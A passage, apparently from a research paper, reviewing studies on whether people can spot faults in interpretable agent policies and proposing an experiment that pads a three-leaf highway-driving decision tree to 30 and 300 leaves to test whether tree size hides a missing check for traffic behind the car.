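None of these studies directly measured how the share of faults people find changes as an agent's policy grows. The two capture-the-flag experiments varied the complexity of specifications and detected no effect on accuracy. The MicroRTS study lengthened programs, but its participants only gave ratings and matched videos.

The padding method from the MicroRTS study suggests a way to test how tree size affects the reader. Researchers could start with the three-leaf highway tree and add tests that never change the car's action, until they had versions with 30 and 300 leaves. All three trees would produce the same driving, and all three would lack a test for traffic behind the car. Some participants would predict the car's actions, and others would have a fixed time to report anything dangerous.

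If people predicted well at every size but found the fault less often in larger trees, size would be the obstacle, and pruning might help. But they might miss the fault just as often in a tree with three leaves, because they would still have to think of the fast car themselves.
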